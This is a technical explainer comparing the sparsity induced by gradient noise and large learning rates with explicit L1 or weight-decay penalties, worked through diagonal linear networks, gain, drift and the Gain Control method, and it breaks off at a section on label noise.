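# Sparsity from gradient noise and large learning rates, compared with explicit penalties

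## What gradient noise, large learning rates and sparsity penalties are

A neural network computes its output from adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of examples. Many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights, called interpolators, fit the examples exactly. Interpolators all give the same outputs on the training data, but they can give different outputs on new inputs, and they can use anywhere from a few neurons to all of them.

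Networks trained with noisy gradients and large learning rates often reach sparser solutions, even though the loss has no term that rewards sparsity. This is an example of implicit regularisation, a preference for certain solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than the loss. A more direct way to get sparsity is an explicit penalty, a term that the designer adds to the loss with a coefficient that sets its strength. The practical question is how far, and how reliably, gradient noise and large learning rates can replace such a penalty.

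### Many exact fits, one result

The smallest case is a linear model with two coefficients and a single training example. If the input is (1, 2) and the target is 2, any pair with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits exactly, including (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8). Gradient descent from zero can only move along the direction of the input, so it stops at (0.4, 0.8), the interpolator closest to the origin, which uses both coefficients. A very small penalty on the sum of absolute values instead leads to a solution at or very close to (0, 1), which uses only one coefficient.

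*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case. When there are more coefficients (d) than examples (n), the interpolators fill a space of at least d − n dimensions. In this plain linear model, the learning rate doesn't affect the solution, provided training converges. It matters when weights multiply one another, as in a diagonal linear network, where each coefficient is the product of two trained weights.

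Deep networks that fit the same training data perfectly (interpolators) can differ greatly in accuracy on unseen data. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. From random starting weights, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 84.8% on unseen ones. When they trained the same network on random labels before switching to the correct ones, training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy was 56.0%. Adding a penalty on squared weights and randomly altered copies of the images raised test accuracy to 94.7% from the random start and 94.2% from the random-label start. So noisy training does not find a good interpolator from every starting point, and explicit regularisation nearly eliminated the difference between these two. However, Liu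 and colleagues used only standard learning-rate schedules, and they allow that an enormous learning rate for a few iterations might also have overcome the bad start.

The "volume hypothesis" is another reason for caution about crediting the training procedure. It holds that, among networks that fit the training data exactly, those that generalise well occupy more of the space of possible weights, so almost any search would find one. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated these volumes for small networks with two-valued weights and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. They measured test accuracy, not sparsity, but a sparse network at the end of a noisy run is likewise weak evidence that the noise made it sparse. Varying the noise or the learning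 rate while holding everything else fixed gives better evidence.

### Gradient noise and its scale

Full-batch gradient descent (GD) computes the exact gradient of the loss over the whole training set at every step, multiplies it by the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weights θ. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of B examples. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, split the estimate into two parts:

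$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla L(\theta_t) + \xi_t\big)$$

Here ∇L is the full gradient and ξ is the gradient noise, the difference between the batch gradient and the full one. The noise averages to zero, and its covariance is roughly Σ(θ)/B, where Σ(θ) measures how much the gradient varies from example to example at the current weights.

The usual measure of noise strength is η/B, and a short calculation gives the reason. One step adds a random displacement with covariance η²Σ/B. To cover a stretch of training of length τ, counted as the number of steps times η, SGD needs τ/η steps. If Σ changes little along the way, the random displacements add up to

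$$\frac{\tau}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\eta^2\,\Sigma}{B} = \tau\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,\Sigma$$

A run with η = 0.1 and batches of 128 therefore has about the same noise as a run with η = 0.2 and batches of 256. Practitioners call this the linear scaling rule.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a closely related quantity, η(N/B − 1), where N is the number of training examples. The factor of N appears because they write the loss as a sum over examples rather than an average. The quantity is zero when the batch is the whole training set, as it should be. When they trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits, the batch size with the best test accuracy grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude.

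According to *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), the ratio η/B should govern training only while the learning rate stays far below a critical value, beyond which the curvature of the loss becomes the main influence. This limit matters here because the learning rates of interest are large. Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, located the boundaries between training regimes in a one-layer classifier and found the same arrangement in deep networks. When η/B is small enough, SGD behaves like GD. When the batch exceeds a critical size, which grows as a power of the number of training examples, a large first step rather than the noise determines how big the weights become. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives a square-root rule, in place of the linear one, for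 adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size.

Even where η/B is the right ratio, the noise also depends on Σ(θ), which changes as the weights move. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) show this for the squared loss in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*. SGD with one example per step is equivalent to GD with randomly perturbed labels, where the variance of the perturbation is proportional to the current training loss. The noise vanishes at an interpolator and persists only while the loss stays high, which is why they focus on loss stabilisation, a long plateau of the training loss under a large learning rate during which the weights still change.

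### Why 2/η is a threshold

A large learning rate also has an effect even without gradient noise. For example, the loss ½ax² has second derivative, or curvature, a everywhere. Its gradient is ax, so one step of GD turns x into (1 − ηa)x. The distance from the minimum at x = 0 shrinks if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means that a is below 2/η. If a is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

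*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses a curvature of 20, for which the largest stable learning rate is 0.1. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 20η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.09 the multiplier is −0.8, so a starting error of 1 becomes −0.8, 0.64, −0.51 and so on towards zero. At η = 0.11 the multiplier is −1.2, so the error becomes −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 and keeps growing in size.

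With many weights, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, replaces a. On a quadratic loss, each eigenvector of the Hessian gives a separate one-dimensional problem whose curvature is the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and for a given learning rate it alone determines whether GD diverges. A solution with low sharpness is called flat.

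Because the loss of a neural network is not quadratic, GD can cross the threshold without diverging. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch GD at η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Once the sharpness had climbed to 200, the weights began to swing along the sharpest direction, further each time, and after about 215 more steps the loss spiked. The loss then went back to falling, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold, a regime called the edge of stability. The learning rate thus acts as a ceiling on sharpness under GD. When they cut it from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through another run, the sharpness immediately started to rise again until it reached the new threshold.

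*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) gives an argument for why sharpness rises to this ceiling, based on the total change in loss. A GD step lowers the loss if the average curvature along the step is below 2/η, and raises it if the curvature is above. The loss can only fall by a finite amount in total, so if the parameters keep moving appreciably and the loss stays bounded, the curvature, averaged with more weight on longer steps, has to approach 2/η. In Litman's run on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.5, the sharpness levelled off near 2/η = 4. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds this rise only when the sharpness at which training would stabilise exceeds the sharpness at the start, and when the effective learning rate allows it.

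This threshold depends on the optimiser. Standard momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, raises it to (2 + 2m)/η for a momentum setting m, which gives 380 instead of 200 when m = 0.9. Under SGD, sharpness does not settle at any fixed value, though Cohen and colleagues note that larger learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower. They do not claim that low sharpness improves performance on new data. Sharpness also does not measure the number of zeros, so a flat solution is not necessarily sparse.

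### Sparsity of what?

Sparsity means few non-zero parts, and the word says little until one adds which parts. Four kinds come up in this literature.

Sparsity of weights is the most fine-grained kind. The obvious measure is the number of non-zero weights, but *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (2023) points out that this count is sensitive to tiny changes. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has one non-zero entry, but changing the zeros to 0.001 gives it four. The Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, falls only from 0.75 to about 0.747. Gradient training seldom produces exact zeros by itself, so any reported count depends on the cut-off below which a weight is treated as zero.

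Neuron sparsity means that whole units contribute nothing, either because their weights are all zero or because they never activate on any input. *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), explains that engineers like it because removing a neuron deletes a row or column of a weight matrix and leaves a smaller, ordinary network. Scattered zero weights save less in practice, because the computer has to store the positions of the nonzero ones.

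Activations are the outputs of neurons for one particular input, and their sparsity changes from input to input. A network might need every neuron and still use only a tenth of them on any given image. Activation sparsity is easy to count with the common ReLU unit, which outputs exactly zero for every negative input. Andriushchenko and colleagues use a stricter measure, the feature sparsity coefficient, which is the average fraction of activations in a layer that are both non-zero and distinct. Two activations count as one if their correlation is at least 0.95. A value of 100% means a fully dense layer. Counting exact zeros is less useful in modern language models. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for assessing how much activation sparsity a model can tolerate.

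Low rank is sparsity in a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs along each of its principal directions. A two-by-two matrix of ones has no zero entries, but its singular values are 2 and 0, so its rank is one. A large identity matrix has full rank even though most of its entries are zero. In practice, researchers measure rank by counting the singular values above a fixed fraction of the largest.

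These measures can disagree within a single experiment. When Andriushchenko and colleagues fitted a two-layer network to twelve points on a line, the rank of the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights fell during training because activations, not weights, went to zero.

### How a penalty produces exact zeros

The L1 penalty adds the sum of absolute values of the coefficients to the loss, multiplied by a chosen strength. Its effect is easiest to see on one number. Suppose the data alone would put a coefficient at u, and the penalty has strength μ. The compromise w minimises

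$$\tfrac12 (u-w)^2 + \mu|w|$$

If w is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives w = u − μ, which is positive only when u is larger than μ. If w is negative, the solution is w = u + μ, which requires u to be below −μ. When u is between −μ and μ, the minimum is at exactly zero, because any non-zero w would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the rest of the objective. This rule is usually called soft thresholding (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011, *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*). It moves every coefficient towards zero by μ and sets to zero any that would cross it. With μ = 0.5, the inputs (3, 0.4) become (2.5, 0).

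Weight decay penalises the sum of squares instead. With the penalty ½μw², the solution is u/(1 + μ), so the same inputs become (2, 0.27). Both shrink, but neither becomes zero. The L1 penalty can set a coefficient to exactly zero because it pushes with the same force however small the coefficient gets, whereas the push from a squared penalty weakens in proportion to the coefficient.

Bach and colleagues also show that applying the penalty to the length of a group of weights keeps or removes the group as a whole. If (3, 0.4) is treated as one group, it becomes about (2.50, 0.33), so the small weight stays nonzero. If each group holds the weights of one neuron, the penalty removes neurons. The trace-norm penalty soft-thresholds singular values, which lowers rank.

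For a convex loss, such as that of linear regression, a standard algorithm alternates a gradient step with soft thresholding by η times the coefficient. Changing η affects the algorithm's speed but not the minimum it approaches. Deep networks lack that guarantee, but the coefficient can still be set separately from η. For example, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, a 2026 paper, describes a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with an L1 coefficient of 2×10⁻⁵. Over about a million tokens of text, the model averaged fewer than 30 non-zero activations across its layers.

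### What "controllable" means

A method that makes networks sparse is controllable to the extent that it meets five conditions.

1. Its strength can change without changing the speed of training. Andriushchenko and colleagues count this against the learning rate, which drives optimisation and regularisation at once and is harder to tune for that reason. Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate offers a partial way out.

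2. The user can choose the target. Someone who wants fewer neurons can write a penalty on neurons. The shape of gradient noise comes from the model and the data.

3. The response is predictable, so that a small turn of the dial has a small effect in a known direction. Bach and colleagues report that performance is usually robust to small changes in a penalty's coefficient. For the learning rate even the direction can be in doubt: in the diagonal networks of Even and colleagues, a larger one helps SGD find sparse solutions and can hinder GD.

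4. A setting that works on one model carries over to others, or there is a rule for converting it. The linear scaling rule is such a rule for batch size, within the limits above.

5. The cost is known in advance, in accuracy as well as computation. Hoefler and colleagues describe a typical curve in which mild sparsity improves accuracy, a long middle range leaves it roughly level, and too much makes it drop quickly. A user needs to know where on that curve a given setting will land. Too large a learning rate has its own version of the drop: in the twelve-point experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues found rates at which the network could no longer fit all the training points.

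## Sparse linear regression with a two-layer diagonal network

Researchers can calculate how gradient noise and the learning rate change the solution in a two-layer diagonal linear network, where each regression coefficient is the product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. They usually test this model on sparse regression, where only a few features determine the target and there are fewer examples than features. Many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, and training may or may not find one that uses only those few features.

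### How training picks an interpolator

Write g for the derivative of the loss with respect to one coefficient β. A step of GD changes both of its weights:

$$u \leftarrow u-\eta g\,v,\qquad v\leftarrow v-\eta g\,u$$

Training usually starts at u = √2·α and v = 0, where α is a small positive number. The coefficient then starts at zero but is free to move, because u is not zero. The steps look simpler in terms of p = (u + v)/√2 and m = (u − v)/√2, which both start at α:

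$$p\leftarrow(1-\eta g)\,p,\qquad m\leftarrow(1+\eta g)\,m,\qquad \beta=\tfrac12\,(p^2-m^2)$$

Each step multiplies p and m, so a coefficient grows exponentially for as long as its gradient keeps the same sign. Exponential growth magnifies small differences between features. For example, with a single training point with input (1, 2) and target 2, plain gradient descent stops at (0.4, 0.8). The second coefficient's gradient is always twice the first's. With α = 0.01 and a very small learning rate, the second coefficient gets close to 1 once its accumulated gradient (η times g, summed over the steps) reaches about 4.95. By then, the first coefficient has accumulated half as much and has reached only 0.007. Training ends at about (0.007, 0.996). Starting from α = 0.1 gives (0.07, 0.97), and α = 1 gives (0.38, 0.81), almost the same as the plain linear model.

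Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved the general rule for gradient flow, which is the limit of GD as the learning rate goes to zero. If gradient flow reaches an interpolator, it is the one with the smallest hyperbolic entropy:

$$\psi_\alpha(\beta)=\tfrac12\sum_j\Big[\beta_j\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\big(\beta_j/\alpha^2\big)-\sqrt{\beta_j^2+\alpha^4}+\alpha^2\Big]$$

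Under gradient flow, p and m change by inverse factors, so their product stays at α². Solving for β then gives ½ arcsinh(β/α²) = −G, where G is the accumulated gradient. The left side is the slope of ψ, and the right side is a linear combination of the training inputs because every gradient of the squared loss is one. The difference between any two interpolators is orthogonal to all the inputs, so at the end of training, moving toward another interpolator doesn't change ψ to first order. Since ψ is convex, the final β minimizes ψ among the interpolators.

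The size of the initialisation, α, affects the solution through the slope of ψ. When a coefficient is much smaller than α², the slope is about β/(2α²), which is proportional to β, as with a penalty on squares. A large α therefore gives the interpolator with the smallest sum of squares. When a coefficient is much larger than α², the slope is about ½ ln(2β/α²), which changes slowly with β. With α = 0.01, it rises only from 4.6 at β = 0.5 to 4.95 at β = 1. The L1 penalty has a constant slope for positive coefficients, so a small α gives an interpolator close to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

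Woodworth and colleagues considered random Gaussian inputs with r useful features out of d. The interpolator with the smallest L1 norm predicts well with on the order of r·ln d examples, while the one with the smallest L2 norm needs on the order of d.

### What a small initialisation costs

A small α can give sparse solutions without relying on noise or a large learning rate, but the solution approaches the minimum L1 norm very slowly as α shrinks. The error falls only like 1/ln(1/α²), so Woodworth and colleagues needed an exponentially small α to guarantee a nearly minimal L1 norm, and they proved that some problems require one. By contrast, a polynomially large α is enough to approach the opposite, large-α limit. Training also slows down as α shrinks, because it starts closer to the point where all weights are zero. This is a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is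 not at a minimum. They suggest using the largest α that still generalises, which is extremely small when the number of examples is close to the minimum needed and much larger with only slightly more examples.

Depth changes this trade-off. When each coefficient is built from three or more layers of weights, a polynomially small α suffices, and the small-α limit is still the L1 norm. By contrast, an explicit penalty on squared weights in a D-layer network is equivalent to penalising the absolute values of the coefficients raised to the power 2/D, which favours sparsity more strongly than L1 when D is above 2. So implicit regularisation doesn't always select the interpolator with the smallest weights.

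With two layers, however, weight decay gives exactly the L1 penalty. Among weights with u·v = β, the penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) is smallest when both have size √|β|, and it then equals λ|β|. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) compares this explicit penalty with stopping gradient flow early. When the coefficients start at a very small size of order ε, their average over training up to time t approximately minimises the Lasso objective with coefficient 1/s, where s = 2t/ln(1/ε). The match is exact if, as s grows, each Lasso coefficient multiplied by s moves in only one direction. This condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with three examples and four features. In the plotted examples, including ones that violated the condition, the averaged coefficients gave a Lasso objective within 4% of the minimum.

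Stopping time can therefore replace the L1 coefficient in this model, with a known conversion between the two. Using stopping time this way requires neither gradient noise nor a large learning rate, so it is a useful baseline for judging both.

### Gradient noise acts like a smaller initialisation

Noise affects the solution through the product p·m. One step multiplies this product by (1 − ηg)(1 + ηg) = 1 − (ηg)². Gradient flow keeps the product at α², but steps of finite size reduce it as long as ηg is not too large. Zero-mean noise in the gradient increases the average of g², so noisy steps reduce the product further. The weights end up where they would have if training had started from a smaller α.

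Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked this out for stochastic gradient flow, a continuous-time model of SGD. They gave the random part of the model two properties of real SGD noise in this network. Its variance is proportional to the current training loss, and it pushes the weights only in directions that the training inputs allow. For learning rates below an explicit bound, they proved that with high probability the flow reaches an interpolator, and that this interpolator minimises the hyperbolic entropy with α replaced by

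$$\alpha_\infty=\alpha\,\exp\!\Big(-2\eta\,s_j\int_0^\infty L(\beta_t)\,dt\Big)$$

where s_j is the average square of feature j in the training set. The integral is the total area under the training-loss curve. A loss that falls slowly leaves a larger area, a smaller α∞ and a sparser solution. Randomly perturbing the labels adds to this area and strengthens the effect.

Their experiments used 40 examples, 100 features and 5 non-zero coefficients. GD and SGD used the same learning rate, the largest at which training converged. Across a range of α values, SGD reached a lower validation loss than GD, and the sparsifying effects differed by more than a factor of ten. To test the mechanism directly, they computed α∞ from the recorded losses of an SGD run that started from α = 0.01, then ran GD from α∞, without noise. GD converged to about the same solution as SGD.

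This restart is good evidence that noise works through the effective initialisation. In this model, a suitable starting point could therefore achieve everything that noise does. SGD still needs less computation. In the restart experiment, the two validation losses fell at about the same rate per step, but each step of SGD used one example instead of all 40. However, α∞ depends on the whole run, so nobody can know its exact value in advance. Pesme and colleagues could only bound it, using the smallest L1 norm of any interpolator, which a user does not know either.

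They also point out that the result would not hold if the noise were equally strong in every direction, because it would then push the weights outside the span of the inputs.

### The gain

Even and colleagues removed the continuous-time approximation and analysed GD and SGD at actual learning rates. If the run converges to an interpolator, that interpolator approximately minimises the hyperbolic entropy with an effective initialisation for each coefficient:

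$$\alpha_\infty^2=\alpha^2\exp\Big(-\sum_k q(\eta g_k)\Big),\qquad q(x)=-\ln\lvert 1-x^2\rvert$$

Here g_k is the batch gradient for that coefficient at step k. They call the sum of the q terms the gain. The formula follows from the multiplication rule above, because each step multiplies p·m by 1 − (ηg)².

Suppose the scaled gradient ηg is 0.5 for ten steps. Each step multiplies α² by 0.75, so α² falls by a factor of about 18 in total, and the gain is ln 18, or about 2.9. With half the learning rate and twice as many steps, the scaled gradient is 0.25 for twenty steps, and α² falls only by a factor of about 3.6. For small x, q(x) is close to x², so the gain over a fixed stretch of training is roughly proportional to the learning rate and is zero in gradient flow. At a scaled gradient of exactly 1, the gain is infinite, and beyond √2, a step makes the effective initialisation larger.

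The formula holds for any sequence of learning rates, provided that training converges. Even and colleagues proved convergence separately for rates below a constant divided by L·B, where L measures the curvature of the batch losses and B bounds the size of the coefficients. In that range, the gain summed over all coefficients grows with the learning rate. For Gaussian inputs with variance σ², its expected total is of order

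$$\eta\,\frac{\sigma^2 d}{b}\,\ln\!\big(1/\alpha\big)\,\lVert\beta^\star\rVert_1$$

where b is the batch size and β* is the interpolator with the smallest L1 norm. The total therefore depends on η/b, as in the linear scaling rule. With 20 training examples, SGD with one example per batch accumulates about 20 times as much gain as GD at the same learning rate.

The gain is much harder to control at learning rates above the proven range. As the learning rate approaches the largest value at which training converges, the weights oscillate and the loss takes longer to reach zero. The gain can become arbitrarily large, so a small change in the learning rate can lead to a very different solution.

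In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) extended this kind of analysis to any number of layers. They too describe the solution through a perturbed initialisation, which they relate to a weighted L1 norm. For GD, the leading term of their bound on the perturbation is proportional to the largest learning rate used. Earlier results for deeper networks followed gradient flow step by step and needed exponentially small learning rates. The new bound limits the size of the perturbation but does not give its direction. It applies only when the learning rate is small enough that no weight changes by more than a fraction 1/(2L) in one step, where L is the number of layers.

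### Why large learning rates help SGD and hurt GD

A larger gain means a smaller effective initialisation, which should make the solution sparser. Even and colleagues found that it does for SGD but not for GD. Their main experiment had 20 examples, 30 Gaussian features, 3 non-zero coefficients, noiseless targets and α = 0.1. At small learning rates, both methods gave the gradient-flow solution. As the learning rate rose, SGD's test loss fell and GD's rose. The differences were largest just below the rate at which each method stopped converging.

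The explanation is that the gain differs from one coefficient to another. For a small α, the function that training minimises is approximately

$$\sum_j\Big(\ln\frac1\alpha+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Gain}_j\Big)\,|\beta_j|$$

This is an L1 norm with a separate weight for each coefficient. If all the gains are equal, so are the weights, and a larger gain only brings the function closer to the ordinary L1 norm. If the gain is concentrated on the coefficients that should be non-zero, those coefficients are penalized most heavily. With α = 0.1, the weight without any gain is about 2.3. Ten steps with a scaled gradient of 0.5 raise it to about 3.7. In the example with input (1, 2), the right answer (0, 1) has a larger penalty than (2, 0) once the second coefficient's weight is more than twice the first's. Reducing every α towards zero does not help if the logarithms keep the wrong proportions.

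GD's gain is largest on the useful features, which is the wrong place for it. All coefficients are zero at the start of training, so with centred Gaussian inputs of unit variance, the full-batch gradient is roughly −β*. This is large in magnitude for the useful features and close to zero for the others. SGD computes its gradient from one example x, and the gradient for feature j is −x_j times the target. The same random target multiplies every x_j, so the gradients are of similar size for all features. If three coefficients of β* equal 1 and the rest are zero, the expected squared gradient from one example is 5 for the useful features and 3 for the others. For the full gradient over many examples, the squared gradient is close to 1 for the useful features and 0 for the others.

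In Even and colleagues' runs, the first few steps largely determined how the gain was distributed, though they did not prove that this early pattern persists. They checked this with 100 sets of random inputs, each with 50 examples, 100 features and 4 non-zero coefficients. The gain was similar across coefficients under SGD, but much larger for the four non-zero ones under GD.

So η/b can predict the total gain without predicting whether the solution will be sparse. Raising the batch size and the learning rate together keeps the total gain about the same, but as the batch approaches the whole training set, the gain shifts onto the useful features and sparse recovery gets worse.

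The edge of stability also helps explain why GD fails. From a small initialisation, gradient flow ends close to the sparse interpolator. If the sharpness there is above 2/η, GD cannot settle, so it follows gradient flow at first and then starts to oscillate. Near the sparse solution, both weights of every unused feature are close to zero, so almost all of the oscillation is in the useful coefficients. These accumulate gain and drift towards zero until GD reaches a flatter region where it can converge. When SGD runs at a step size just below its own limit, all the coefficients fluctuate and it still recovers the sparse solution.

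In the same setting, a larger learning rate lowered the sharpness of the GD solution, while for SGD it lowered the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Even and colleagues give a rough calculation that minimising the sharpness in this model amounts to minimising the largest coefficient, which spreads the weight over many features. Minimising the sum of the eigenvalues amounts to minimising the L1 norm.

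These results depend on the inputs being centred. When Even and colleagues gave every feature a mean of 5, large learning rates helped GD as well as SGD. A large shared mean dominates the first gradients and makes them nearly equal across features, even in a full batch. If only the useful features have a non-zero mean, large learning rates should again do harm. If the mean is orthogonal to the sparse solution, the mean should have no effect. Subtracting the mean from the data, a routine step, can therefore determine whether raising the learning rate makes the solution sparser or denser.

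### The drift

The approximation above leaves out one term. Even and colleagues showed that large learning rates also move the reference point from which the entropy measures distance away from zero. Under their assumptions on the learning rate, this shift is at most α², which is tiny compared with the coefficients, and they ignored it.

Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, argue that at large learning rates the shift matters. They rewrite the exact result so that the solution minimises

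$$\psi_{\alpha_\infty}(\beta)+\tfrac12\sum_j D_j\,\beta_j,\qquad D_j=\sum_k\left(\ln\left|\frac{1+z_k}{1-z_k}\right|-2z_k\right)$$

where z_k is the scaled gradient ηg for coefficient j at step k. They call D the drift. The gain raises the price of a coefficient whether it is positive or negative. The drift makes one sign cheaper and the other dearer.

A tiny shift in the reference point can matter because the entropy is very steep near zero. After ten steps with a scaled gradient of −0.5 and α = 0.1, the reference point has moved by less than 0.001, but this drift lowers the penalty on a positive coefficient by about 0.5. The gain from the same steps raises the penalty by about 1.4, so the drift cancels roughly a third of the increase. Early in training, a useful feature with a positive coefficient has a negative gradient, so the drift then favours the sparse solution.

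The drift from one step is roughly (2/3)z³, while the gain is roughly z², so the share that the drift can cancel depends strongly on the size of the steps:

| Scaled gradient (size) | Gain per step | Drift per step (size) | Share of the gain cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0007 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.099 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 1.661 | 1.144 | 69% |

Ignoring the drift is therefore harmless at small learning rates. The drift never fully cancels a coefficient's gain as long as the scaled gradient stays below 1 in absolute value.

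Sanyal and colleagues proved that the drift builds up while gradients keep their sign and stops building up when successive gradients nearly reverse. Gradients tend to keep their sign for many steps before GD reaches the edge of stability, and they nearly reverse from step to step at the edge. The drift of a step changes sign with the gradient, so pairs of steps almost cancel, but the gain depends on the square of the gradient and continues to rise. Time spent oscillating therefore adds gain on the useful features without the drift that would offset it. In a small three-feature example, however, GD ended closer to the sparse solution at a learning rate of 0.3, where it stayed below the edge, than at 0.4, where it oscillated.

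They also proved a bound on how far the final coefficients can be from a sparse interpolator β*. It requires a condition on the data: any change to the coefficients that leaves all the fits unchanged must alter the useful coefficients by at most c times as much as the others, in total absolute value. If c is below 1, β* is the only interpolator with the smallest L1 norm. The bound is

$$\lVert\hat\beta-\beta^\star\rVert_1\le(1+c)\,A\,\sinh\!\big(cR+D_{\text{off}}\big)$$

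A is the sum of the effective initialisations α∞² over the unused features, and D_off is the largest drift among them. R is the largest value of |arcsinh(β*/α∞²) + D| over the useful features. Gain on the unused features tightens the bound by reducing A, while gain on the useful features loosens it by increasing R, unless drift of the opposite sign offsets the increase.

To check that the drift is needed, Sanyal and colleagues trained a network with GD on 48 examples with 768 features and 4 non-zero coefficients. At each checkpoint, they computed the interpolator that the theory predicts from the gain and drift so far. The prediction converged to the actual GD solution when it included both terms, but it was much denser with the gain alone. The gradient-flow prediction, which includes neither term, was the sparsest of the three. In this experiment, the drift offset only part of the loss of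 sparsity caused by the gain, and a very small learning rate would have avoided that loss entirely.

### Gain Control

Since the trouble with GD is where the gain goes, Sanyal and colleagues changed the update to move it. Their method, Gain Control, replaces the usual step with

$$u\leftarrow\frac{(1+z^2)\,u-z\,v}{\sqrt M},\qquad v\leftarrow\frac{(1+z^2)\,v-z\,u}{\sqrt M}$$

where z is again the scaled gradient for the coefficient, and M is the largest value of 1 + z² + z⁴ over all the coefficients. The added z² terms strengthen the weights whose gradients are large, and dividing by √M shrinks all the weights by the same factor. The gain of a coefficient in one step becomes

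$$\ln M-\ln\,(1+z^2+z^4)$$

Gain Control adds no gain to the coefficient with the largest gradient and the most to those with no gradient. Suppose a useful feature has a scaled gradient of 0.5, the largest, and an unused one has a gradient of zero. Ordinary GD adds a gain of 0.29 to the useful feature and nothing to the unused one, while Gain Control adds nothing to the useful feature and 0.27 to the unused one.

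The update adjusts how the gain is divided between coefficients, and the drift changes with it. It does not set the number of non-zero coefficients, and it has no setting that corresponds to the strength of an L1 penalty. It uses gradient size as an indicator of which features are useful, so they do not have to be identified in advance. This indicator is good for centred data, where the useful features have the largest full-batch gradients. It would presumably be much worse for data with a large shared mean, where the first gradients are nearly equal.

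The main test used the same kind of problem, with 48 examples, 768 features, 4 non-zero coefficients and α = 0.03. Sanyal and colleagues compared Gain Control with GD and with SGD in batches of 12, all at a learning rate of 0.35 for the first 500 of 10,000 epochs (passes over the training set) and 0.05 for the rest. All three runs reached the edge of stability. Gain Control finished much closer to the true sparse coefficients than GD or SGD. It kept this advantage when the learning rate fell gradually from 0.35 to 0.05 and when it was constant at 0.1, although at 0.1 it converged more slowly than GD and SGD.

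The proof that Gain Control converges assumes full-batch gradients and a constant learning rate below a small bound, which depends on the data and on the size of an interpolating solution, so it does not cover the large rates in this test. At a rate of 0.35, the method needed the later cut to 0.05 to converge. Sanyal and colleagues did not include the Lasso in the comparison, although people use it most often for sparse regression.

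SGD did poorly here, which seems to conflict with the earlier result that large learning rates help it. Differences in batch size and number of features could explain this. Even and colleagues used one example per batch and 1.5 features per example, while Sanyal and colleagues used a quarter of the training set per batch and 16 features per example. A larger batch brings the gradient closer to the full gradient, so the gain should concentrate more on the useful features. This explanation remains a guess because neither experiment varied the batch size and the number of features separately.

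Sanyal and colleagues also looked for gain and drift outside the diagonal model. They trained DeiT-Small, a transformer image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs for 300 epochs with the Muon optimiser. For each attention head, the unit that determines which parts of the image to combine, they multiplied the query and key matrices and treated the singular values of the product as the coefficients of a diagonal network, so that sparsity means low rank. The drift rose early and levelled off, while the gain kept growing throughout training, as in the diagonal model. Across three combinations of batch size and learning rate, the runs with the most drift ended with the lowest effective rank. However, three runs are very few, the calculation ignores the rotation of the singular directions during training, and Muon does not update coordinates separately as the theory assumes. Sanyal and colleagues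 call the result only suggestive.

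## Training with randomly perturbed labels

Label noise is easier to set than the noise from sampling batches, which disappears once the network fits the data. At every step, the experimenter adds a fresh random number, with mean zero and variance σ², to each label in the batch and then computes the gradient as usual. No network can fit labels that keep changing, so the noise continues even at an interpolator of the original labels. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, point out that two-valued label noise is the same as ordinary SGD on a doubled training set, where every example appears once with its label too high and once too low by the same amount.

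The variance σ² can be set independently of the learning rate and the batch size, so if gradient noise can replace an explicit penalty anywhere, it should be able to here.

### An example with two weights

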